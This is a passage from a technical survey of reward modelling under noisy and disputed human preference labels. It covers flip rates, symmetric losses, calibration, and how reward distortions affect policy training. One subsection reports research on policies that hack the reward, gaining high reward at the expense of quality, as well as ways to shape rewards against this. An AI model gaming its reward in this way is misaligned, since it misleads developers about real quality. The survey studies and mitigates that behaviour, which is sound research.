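At the minimiser, a model trained with a symmetric loss gives every favourite the same extreme prediction, so recalibration can only replace it with the favourites' average win rate. If the favourite's win probability η is 0.9 in half of the pairs and 0.6 in the other half, that average is 0.75. The recalibrated model has an expected calibration error of zero, but it gives close contests and clear ones the same probability. Its Brier score on clean labels is 0.1875, compared with 0.165 for a model that predicts each pair's η. If training stops before the minimiser, wider gaps may still mark the clearer preferences, and isotonic regression can recover some of the difference.

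## Rater disagreement and errors that depend on the pair

Most of the results so far assume the same flip rate for every pair. Annotators probably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, or when they are long and hard to follow. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, consider a constant rate unrealistic for this reason. A more basic problem is that a vote against the majority may be a sincere preference rather than a mistake.

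### When the flip rate varies between pairs

If ε now stands for the flip rate of one particular pair, the noise formula still holds for that pair:

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½).

Label noise doesn't change the majority label for a pair as long as that pair's flip rate is below one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that an algorithm whose accuracy on recorded labels approaches the best possible also approaches the best possible accuracy on clean labels. The loss need not be symmetric, but the model must be flexible enough to fit the recorded labels this well.

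Because the factor 1 − 2ε differs between pairs, the recorded probabilities no longer show which preference is stronger.

| Pair | True η | Flip rate | Recorded η̃ | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long essays | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Two short answers | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.05 |

People agree more about the essays, but the model learns a smaller reward gap for them. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression cannot correct this because neither can reverse the order of the model's probabilities, and changing 0.66 to 0.9 and 0.74 to 0.8 would reverse it.

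Menon and colleagues show that one half is the only threshold that stays the same when labels are flipped at random. Suppose a developer wants to find pairs on which more than 80% of people agree. At a flip rate of 0.1, these are the pairs with a recorded frequency above 0.74, but at a flip rate of 0.3 the cut-off is 0.62. A pair with a recorded frequency of 0.70 would therefore qualify at the higher flip rate but not at the lower one.

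Labelling mistakes keep the probabilities in the same order if they are most common on evenly split pairs and become rarer as agreement grows. When η is above one half, both factors in the formula then increase with η, so their product does too. Menon and colleagues tested this kind of noise on images of the digits 6 and 7, flipping labels more often for images near the boundary between the two. With about 45% of labels flipped, ordinary regularised least squares was 69% accurate, while an algorithm that learns the shape of the probability curve along with the scores was 81% accurate. With few labels flipped, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

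A reward model can still misorder responses under such errors. Suppose the true rewards are 5 for A, 5.2 for B, 2.6 for C and 0 for D, and annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. They flip none of the labels on A and D, but 10% of those on the two closer pairs. The model learns gaps of 5, 1.69 and 1.69, so it puts A 1.6 ahead of B although B is slightly better. In the earlier example with a constant flip rate, the model erred in the opposite direction.

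Some errors of this type are easier to repair than constant flips. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates them by raising the temperature, which divides every reward gap by a larger number. The paper does this for labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, but the method also applies to ordinary comparisons. Doubling the temperature is equivalent to a flip rate of nearly 25% on close calls, 19% at η = 0.9 and 8% at η = 0.99. The recorded gaps still add up across pairs, so the rewards keep their order, and doubling all the gaps restores the clean probabilities exactly.

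### Further conditions for symmetric losses

With a constant flip rate, the expected symmetric loss on recorded labels is the clean loss, rescaled. If the rate varies across pairs, each pair's loss is rescaled by its own factor, and pairs with higher flip rates count for less in the total. This doesn't affect a model that can fit every pair freely, because reweighting the pairs doesn't move the minimum for any of them. For other models, reweighting can change which of two candidate reward models has the lower total loss.

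Suppose a small reward model can tell responses apart only by length, and its data fall into two equal groups. In one group 70% of people prefer the shorter response, and in the other 65% prefer the longer. On clean labels, the sigmoid loss favours shorter responses. If annotators flip 20% of the labels in the first group only, the recorded preference for shorter responses in that group drops to 62%, and the loss favours longer responses. Nishimori and colleagues guarantee that label noise never changes which of two reward functions has the lower loss, but this guarantee therefore requires the flip rate to be the same for every pair.

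*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that a symmetric loss tolerates varying flip rates with any model if the lowest clean loss is zero. Varying flip rates weight the pairs differently, but this cannot raise a loss that is zero on every pair. The condition is severe for preference data because the lowest clean sigmoid loss on a pair is the share of people in the minority. The loss over all pairs can therefore be zero only if everyone agrees about every pair.

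A weaker bound from the same line of work, which Menon and colleagues restate, allows some disagreement. The learned model's clean loss is at most the best clean loss divided by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the highest flip rate of any pair. If the best clean loss is 0.1, as in the running example, and the highest flip rate is 0.4, the bound is 0.5. A model that gives every response the same reward also has a loss of 0.5, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the learned model is any better.

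The sigmoid loss is still guaranteed to learn the right order, as long as the majority is correct for each pair and each pair has some chance of being compared.

### Estimating a rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues use forward correction with a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and the gap between the rewards the model assigns them. After a warm-up phase that relies on what the language model learned first, training alternates between the regression and the language model.

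If the flip rate for every pair is accurate, this loss recovers the clean probabilities. But each recorded frequency depends only on the product (1 − 2ε)(η − ½), so the data alone cannot distinguish labeling errors from close preferences. Distinguishing them relies on the assumption that a few features determine the flip rate.

If the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds one half, the loss pushes the model towards the response that the annotator rejected, which Xu and colleagues call self-correction. This helps only if the estimate is right, and the model fits the recorded labels equally well if every flip rate ε becomes 1 − ε and every preference reverses. The warm-up makes this reversal less likely but does not rule it out.

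### Biases that raters share

A bias that many raters share can push the flip rate above one half. Suppose every careful reader would reject a long, padded answer, but 60% of annotators choose it because it looks thorough. The flip rate for that pair is then 0.6, and adding annotators with the same bias makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. Wu's experiment that reversed every label on the closest pairs was an extreme case, with a flip rate of 1 on those pairs.

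When people's real preferences are divided, a much smaller bias is enough to reverse the majority. Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer the shorter of two answers, but annotators skim 30% of the time and always pick the longer answer when they do. The shorter answer then wins 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of recorded labels, although only 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the labels are wrong.

None of the standard losses recovers the true probability of 0.6. The logistic loss gives 0.42 and the sigmoid loss gives 0. Forward correction with the true average error rate of 18% gives 0.375, which is worse than no correction. It does worse because it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Someone who knew the direction and strength of the bias could recover the true probability by calculating 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. The method of Xu and colleagues would not detect this bias because its features include the size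 of the length difference but not which response is longer.

In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) study errors that can depend on both the item and its clean label, as they do here. They prove that the worst-case excess error of any method is at least proportional to the average noise rate, and conclude that learning requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions. Menon and colleagues avoid this limit in their positive result by assuming that an item's label flips at the same rate whichever clean label it has, and that this rate is below one half.

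### When nobody has made a mistake

A preference for longer responses is a bias only if people would give it up on reflection. Some readers want more detail than others. Pan and colleagues describe the extra disagreement on ambiguous prompts as prompt-dependent noise, whereas *Diverging Preferences* attributes most disagreement to taste and to prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation.

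Three of the researchers classified the causes of disagreement in 50 contested pairs from MultiPref and 50 from HelpSteer2, where 24% of pairs were contested. A pair could have several causes. The researchers agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of just under 0.6).

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
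| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Even the last row does not count annotators' mistakes. Two annotators may disagree because one missed a factual error, or because both noticed it but disagree about how much it matters. But the researchers assigned the causes afterwards, so they may have mistaken some careless votes for matters of taste.

The same study trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and, separately, on every individual vote. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the models gave the response they scored higher an average probability of 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with individual votes. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 0.66 and 0.58. With either kind of label, the reward gaps on contested pairs resembled those on pairs with high agreement. Training on individual votes made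 the models less confident overall, but they did not learn which pairs divided people. A model trained with the logistic loss should learn this given unlimited data, so MultiPref may be too small.

### Two readings of a 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of the recorded labels for a pair favour A. The clean probability is 1 if everyone prefers A and the other 30% of labels are slips, but 0.7 if every label reflects the rater's actual preference. Because the recorded labels are the same in both cases, training with a given loss produces the same predictions.

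| Explanation | Flip rate | Correct probability | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss | Correction assuming 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Some of each | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| All disagreement | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

Mistaking disagreement for error makes the Brier score on clean labels 0.09 worse than it could be, and so does mistaking error for disagreement. A model trained with the sigmoid loss also gives the majority's choice a probability of 1 however large the majority is, so its output doesn't show that a minority of raters disagreed.

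Asking the same people to judge the pair again could show which explanation is right, but collecting more votes would not. If preferences are stable and errors are independent, a person with error rate ε repeats an answer with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². That is 58% if all the minority votes are errors, 82% if the error rate is 0.1, and 100% if nobody makes errors. The second judgment has to be a fresh comparison, because most participants in Wu's choice study did not notice when the page presented a response they had not chosen as their choice. Repetition also cannot reveal a lasting bias, because a biased rater makes the same choice both times.

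### Several reward functions for one population

Halpern and colleagues train a weighted set of reward functions. For the 70/30 pair, the functions that score A higher would have a total weight of 0.7. Each function still gives a definite ordering, so a developer can train a separate language model on each.

A small set of reward functions can provably approximate how annotators split between two responses, A and B. If k annotators are drawn at random and each one's own ordering is used as a reward function, the share of functions that rank A above B estimates the share of annotators who prefer A, with an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions are therefore enough to keep the expected squared error to 0.01 or less. However, nobody observes annotators' complete orderings, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even if every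 vote share is known exactly.

In practice, they build the set one model at a time. The first reward model learns the vote shares, each later one learns the remaining error, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. They trained eight models per dataset, each starting from Llama-3-8B, on data with several judgments per pair.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average majority | Least error of one ordering |
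|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.14 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.07 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (from models) | 76% | 0.06 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.03 |

The last column follows from the average majority. If a single ordering is read as a probability of 0 or 1, its error on each pair is at least the minority's share, so its average squared error is at least the square of the average minority share. Halpern and colleagues found that their sets of two to four reward functions already had a lower error on held-out prompts than the best possible single ordering, and that the gains tapered off at around six.

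This baseline is easy to beat because it is as overconfident as a model at the minimum of the sigmoid loss. An ordinary reward model that predicts 0.7 for the 70/30 pair has no error on that pair. The experiment shows that a few definite orderings can together represent a divided population, but it does not show that they are better calibrated than one model with good probabilities.

The method also treats every vote as a true preference. Flipping 20% of the labels has the same effect on vote shares as giving 20% of the weight to reversed copies of the reward functions, so a calibrated set would include a minority of functions with preferences opposite to the rest. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can drop extreme functions with a limited loss of calibration. Doing so would remove the functions produced by label errors, but also any that represent real people with those views.

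### A mean and a spread for each response

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, keep a single model but have it predict two numbers per response: an average reward r and a standard deviation s. If opinions of each response follow a normal distribution, the probability that a person prefers the first response is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A probability of 0.7 can then mean that two uncontroversial responses are nearly equal in quality, or that one is much better on average but people differ greatly about both. A Bradley-Terry model can express either case only as a small gap.

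Comparisons alone do not determine r and s, because multiplying every r and s by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels for each individual response, one for whether it clears a low quality threshold and one for whether it clears a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has a 90% chance of clearing the lower and a 30% chance of clearing the higher. Under a normal distribution, (r + 1)/s is then 1.28 and (r − 1)/s is −0.52, so s is 2/1.80, or 1.11, and r is 0.42.

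They trained models on vote shares from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The table shows results for two of these datasets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The tests are RewardBench and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preference votes.

| Training data and model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
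| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref, mean and spread | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref, with threshold labels | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3, Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3, mean and spread | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
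| HelpSteer3, with threshold labels | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that majority labels tend to harm calibration, but the MultiPref rows suggest that the effect depends on the test. Majority labels gave the better Brier score on RewardBench, where each pair has one right answer, which favors confident predictions. On real votes, they gave a Brier score of 0.295, worse than the 0.25 of a model that always predicts one half.

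Predicting a spread without the threshold labels made little difference. Adding the labels improved most results, but they came from a strong language model's scores (or, in another version, from an existing reward model), and the other methods in the table didn't use such labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from the information about quality in those scores. The learned spread may also not measure human disagreement, because a single model's scores provide little information about how much people differ.

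If the data record which group each rater belongs to, a model can use those groups instead. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) gives each group of raters with shared values its own temperature. A reward gap of 2.2 then means a preference probability of 0.9 in a group with temperature 1 and 0.7 in a group with temperature 2.6.

### Calibration without a single right answer

Recalibration after training also depends on how the dataset combines votes. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with three clusters of synthetic data. Annotators agree about two clusters and split 70/30 over the third, but the dataset stores only the majority label. Temperature scaling on these labels reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against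 labels from randomly drawn annotators. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which increased the model's confidence even though it was already overconfident about the contested cluster. If the clusters are equally large, complete certainty about the contested one would produce an error of 0.3/3, or 10%.

More flexible methods did no better with the same labels. Platt scaling, for example, had an error of 9.70% against random annotators. Tao and colleagues instead fit the correction to the full distribution of votes. They used real human votes for images and sentence pairs, and simulated votes for medical images. Their best method had 55% to 87% less error against random annotators than ordinary temperature scaling.

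A single randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as the full distribution for fitting a temperature. This is encouraging for preference data, which usually have one vote per pair, because developers do not need many votes on each pair to calibrate a model to the population, as long as they do not replace individual votes with majorities. Votes that contain errors would still calibrate the model to η̃.

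Majority labels can still help with calibration. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested models that rate the severity of cyberbullying, with five annotators per comment. A correction fitted to majority labels improved one model's Brier score from 0.294 to 0.182, and a more flexible correction reached 0.164. The model was very overconfident, so even the wrong target moved it in the right direction. Tao and colleagues found the same for an image classifier, where fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and fitting to the vote distribution gave 3.18.

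*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that studies of training on vote shares usually lack a comparison with label smoothing. In studies without one, a better calibration score may come from softer labels in general rather than from information about where people disagree.

### Whether one policy needs only one ordering

A developer could object, with good reason, that an assistant gives one answer to each prompt, so it needs a single ordering of the answers and doesn't need to know the size of the minority. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, under the usual training objective, any reward with the correct order yields a better policy than the starting model. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, 30% prefer answer B, and the assistant knows nothing about the user. Always giving A satisfies 70% of people, while choosing A and B in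 proportion to their support satisfies only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

Using several reward functions also takes more compute and storage. Halpern and colleagues accept that matching the population is sometimes the wrong aim, and that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions. They keep their sets of reward functions small partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce people's existing biases.

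The objection is weaker if the assistant can do more than choose between A and B. It could show both answers or ask the user to choose, which is worthwhile for a 70/30 split but not for a 99/1 split. A single consistent policy may also depend on the minority's views. According to *Diverging Preferences*, developers who care about differing views often want the model to refuse if any users think it should, or to ask for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. If a reward model gives the majority's choice a probability of 1 in every pair, developers cannot use it to decide when to apply such a rule.

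## Effects on response selection and policy training

Some uses of a reward model require only that it rank responses correctly. Best-of-N selection, for example, generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Training a language model on the rewards also uses the gaps between them, and some other uses need the preference probabilities themselves.

### Choosing the best of several responses

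*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the effect of best-of-N selection. Let C be the probability that a response gets a higher reward than a random response from the same language model. If ties are negligible, selection multiplies the response's probability by N·C^(N−1). C depends only on the order of the rewards, so narrow and unbounded gaps between rewards lead to the same choice if the order is the same. The damage Wu measured in best-of-64 selection must therefore have come from changes in the order.

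*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. High accuracy on ordinary pairs is a weaker guarantee. With N = 64, half of the selected responses come from the top 1.1% of the model's ranking, so a few errors there can matter more than many elsewhere.

### Why the right order improves a policy

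In RLHF, developers usually train a language model, known as the policy, to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy π from the starting policy π₀, and the weight β determines how heavily it counts. For each prompt, the policy that maximises this objective gives response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The odds between two responses are their starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), so this policy depends on the reward gaps as well as the order.

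Nishimori and colleagues prove that training on a learned reward still improves the policy if the reward orders responses correctly, meaning that it is higher for one response than another whenever the true reward is. For any positive β, the policy that maximises the objective with such a reward has a higher average true reward than the starting policy.

Training multiplies each response's probability by w(y) = e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where r is the learned reward. Because w averages 1 under the starting policy, the change in average true reward equals the covariance between the true reward and w under that policy. Responses with higher true rewards have higher learned rewards and therefore larger values of w, so the covariance is positive and training raises the average true reward. Nishimori and colleagues use this argument for methods such as DPO and a longer one for reinforcement learning, but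 the shorter argument works for both.

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, at least two of which differ in true reward, and a starting policy that gives every response nonzero probability. It also assumes that training finds the exact maximum. The hardest condition to meet is that the reward model must correctly order every pair of responses with different true rewards. A single error can break the guarantee if it gives a bad response the highest reward.

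### Why an improved policy may not be optimal

Suppose a starting policy gives three responses equal probability, their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The table shows the policy that each set of learned rewards would produce. The objective in the last column uses the true rewards.

| Learned rewards | Probabilities of the responses | Average true reward | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
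| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.32 | 0.08 | 1.24 |
| Right order, unbounded gaps | 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| No training | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Label flips can produce the halved rewards in the second row. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, a reward model trained with the logistic loss learns these rewards at a flip rate of about 21%. The policy then improves less than it could. The third row shows the limit of training a reward model with the sigmoid loss. The policy in that row has the highest average true reward but the lowest objective, lower than if the policy were not trained at all.

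Whether the third policy is bad depends on the penalty's purpose. Always giving the best response would be ideal if the true reward captured everything that mattered, but developers also want the policy to keep abilities it already has. Balashankar and colleagues interpret the penalty as a way to balance the earlier fine-tuning task with the new one, and prove that this interpretation holds for log-linear models.

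The penalty also limits the harm from a mistaken reward model, as do narrow reward gaps. Suppose the reward model wrongly ranks the worst response first, the best second and the middle one third. The policy's average true reward is 0 when the gaps are unbounded, because it always gives the worst response, and 0.80 when the gaps between neighbouring responses are 0.5.

### Adjusting the penalty

Because the best policy depends only on r/β, halving β exactly cancels the effect of halving the rewards. Developers normally tune β anyway, so uniform shrinkage is a minor problem.

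Uneven shrinkage is harder to fix. Suppose the true rewards of three responses are 5, 4 and 0, and annotators compare only neighbouring responses, with 20% of labels flipped. The logistic loss shrinks the gap of 1 to 0.57 and the gap of 4 to 1.32. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the true rewards would give the responses probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Lowering β to 0.57 restores the odds between the first two responses, but the worst one appears 2.6% of the time, about five times as often as under the true rewards. Lowering β to 0.38 restores the odds between the best and worst responses, but cuts the second response's probability from 27% to 18%.

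The same penalty coefficient β also applies to every prompt. Flipped labels shrink wide reward gaps by a larger factor than narrow ones, so no single β can correct for the shrinkage on both kinds of prompt.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), this division is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation. The division therefore cancels any shrinkage in the rewards that is uniform within a prompt, even if the amount differs between prompts.

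The division also removes real differences between prompts, so a prompt whose responses are nearly equal in quality can affect training as strongly as one whose responses differ widely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, only the sign of the reward gap remains. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps still affect the result.

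### Reward scale and spread in experiments

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end, but real training may stop earlier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested this by raising the rewards for headings and lists and training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 400 steps at three values of β. The initial rate of change barely depended on β. Formatting later levelled off below the level the formula implies.

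Adding about 0.0065 to β would explain the results, as if training had a hidden penalty. Such a penalty would make retuning β less effective. Halving β from 0.005 to 0.0025 would lower the total penalty only from 0.0115 to 0.009, far too little to make up for halved rewards. But the hidden penalty is a conjecture. In a later test, the estimate was 0.0029 with higher rewards for formatting and zero with lower ones.

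Most of these experiments used RLOO, which does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so a wider spread of rewards within each prompt acts like a higher learning rate. The edited reward models in one experiment had up to 1.56 times the spread of the comparison model. Training with the three that had the widest spread lengthened responses by an average of 134 tokens relative to the comparison run. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal spreads, the difference fell to 68 tokens, although part of the fall came from longer responses in the new comparison run.

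Razin and colleagues examined reward models that rank responses correctly but barely separate the ones the policy is likely to give. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given rise in average reward. The bound is proportional to the variance of the rewards raised to the power −1/3, so halving every reward, which cuts the variance to a quarter, raises the bound by a factor of about 1.6. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

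The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with ArmoRM as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on ArmoRM's judgments, and a sixth was made by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. All six had the same overall scale, so the test concerned the spacing of rewards and not just their size.

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
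|---|---|---|
| Five trained models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed true reward produced slower gains than one of the trained models. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, though these estimates are imprecise with so few models.

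The advantage of a wide spread was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could decline. In a separate comparison of four public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward but not in the true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

None of these experiments used flipped labels, but they bear on what a robust loss can guarantee. A reward model trained with the sigmoid loss can learn the right order while the spacing of its rewards depends on chance and the details of training. Two such models could therefore order responses equally well but train a policy at very different speeds.

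### Limiting large rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied policies that gain high rewards at the expense of quality in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch under several transformations of the same reward. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred each trained model's responses to the starting model's, adjusted for length.

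| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.1% |
| Rescaled by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference probability | 70.8% |

Both kinds of rescaling preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards at any moment. The second divides by the full range of rewards instead of the standard deviation, so it makes rewards smaller relative to the penalty. This may explain much of the difference, and it is consistent with the finding that raising the penalty weight β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues instead emphasise that bounded rewards make it easier for PPO to train the network that predicts future rewards. Their preference-probability method helped less with GRPO, which has no such network.

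That method replaces each reward with σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the new response to the reference. Errors in the reward model's probabilities therefore become errors in the reward used for training. In the running example, a response with a true probability of 0.9 would get a reward of only 0.74 because of the flips.

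When the gaps between rewards are very wide, this transformation can even lose the order of the responses. Every response better than the reference gets a reward close to 1, so training can hardly distinguish a slightly better response from a much better one. A reward model trained to the limit with the sigmoid loss would therefore be a poor choice here, even if it ranked responses perfectly.

### Another meaning of "calibrated"

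Balashankar and colleagues use "calibrated reward" to mean C computed against responses from the starting policy, with ties counting as half. It doesn't measure how often people prefer the response. In the example with three equally likely responses, the calibrated rewards are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, whether the original rewards are 2, 1 and 0, half those values, or any other numbers in the same order.

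Their method replaces the reward with C before training, which removes every distortion that preserves the order of responses, including uneven shrinkage. They show that the resulting policy is optimal for beating the starting policy as often as possible, subject to the usual penalty, so for this aim a reward model only has to order responses correctly.

However, a response counts as a winner here whenever its reward is higher, whether 51% or 99% of people would prefer it. Maximizing human votes requires those probabilities. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the three responses would win 70%, 50% and 30% of votes against random responses from the starting policy. With rewards of 5, 4 and 0, they would win 74%, 58% and 17%, although C is the same in both cases.

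They estimate C from 100 sampled responses per prompt. By their error bound, there is a 95% probability that all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true values. They also adapt the reward to how developers will use the policy. For example, if a system will return the best of four responses, they train on e^(10C), which puts more weight on the highest ranks. Compared with the best alternative method, this raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, as judged by a larger reward model.

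The paper also reports that reward models are typically miscalibrated, based on 100 responses to each of 10 prompts. It tests whether scores rise in a straight line with rank. A model with exactly correct preference probabilities would usually fail this test, because true rewards need not be evenly spread. The result is therefore not evidence that the models' predictions of people's preferences were wrong.

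### Abstaining on doubtful pairs

Some systems act on a prediction only when its probability is high enough, and otherwise ask a person. Suppose the penalty is 1 for choosing the response the person would have rejected and 0.2 for asking. The system should then ask whenever the probability that the person prefers its favoured response is below 0.8. If half of the pairs have η = 0.9 and half have η = 0.6, the ideal policy asks only about the second half, and its average penalty is 0.15.

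With a flip rate of 0.2, models trained with the logistic loss and the sigmoid loss both order every pair correctly. The logistic-loss model predicts 0.74 and 0.56, so the system asks about every pair, at a cost of 0.20. The sigmoid-loss model predicts 1 for every pair in the limit, so the system never asks, and the cost is 0.25.

For the logistic loss, lowering the threshold to 0.68 solves the problem if the flip rate is known and constant. A developer who instead asks about a fixed share of pairs doesn't need to know the rate, because the least certain pairs are still the right ones to ask about. Neither remedy works for the sigmoid loss in the limit, or when flip rates vary enough to change which pairs look least certain.

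### Choosing which pairs to label next

Developers can save money by labelling only the pairs that would improve the reward model most. A simple rule is to choose pairs with predictions near 0.5. Constant symmetric flips do not change which predictions are closest to 0.5, so the rule still works with the logistic loss if the model can fit each pair freely. If flip rates vary, however, the rule favours pairs that annotators often get wrong. In the earlier example of two long essays and two short answers, it would choose the essays, even though people agree more about the essays than about the short answers.

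Rules that calculate the value of a label also need the right probabilities. At a flip rate of 0.2, a label on an evenly matched pair carries 5.9 times as much information about the reward gap as a label on a pair with η = 0.9. A developer who treated the 0.74 learned for the second pair as a clean probability would calculate a ratio of only 1.3, and would spend too much on labels for pairs that are fairly clear.

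The most uncertain pairs also tend to have the least reliable labels. Sun and colleagues calculate that if annotators' ability and the spread of response quality are both modest, only about 67% of labels favour the better response. The figure rises to 84% when the product of squared ability and quality variance is ten times as high. They suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which tends to widen the difference in quality. But their theory also favours pairs that are fairly close in reward, because small errors in extreme probabilities become large errors in the estimated reward gap.

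### Combining several reward models

A developer might add the rewards from one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then choose the response with the higher total. That choice depends on the size of the reward gap between the responses in each model. Suppose response A is 1.5 better for helpfulness and response B is 2.2 better for safety. With the true rewards, B has the higher total by 0.7. If 20% of the safety labels are flipped, training with the logistic loss shrinks B's safety advantage to 1.05, so A has the higher total by 0.45, even though each model still ranks the two responses correctly on its own measure.

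*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) addresses the related problem of combining yes-or-no criteria with continuous reward scores. The method subtracts a fixed mean from each component and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation before adding the components together. It keeps these values fixed because the reward distribution changes quickly early in training, and constantly readjusting them would make training unstable.

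This standardisation can undo uniform shrinkage in one of the models, but not the uneven shrinkage that label flips cause under the logistic loss. At a flip rate of 0.2, a safety gap of 5 is only 4.6 times as large as a gap of 0.5 after training, instead of 10 times. Dividing both gaps by the same standard deviation doesn't change that ratio, so serious safety differences still count for too little relative to minor ones.
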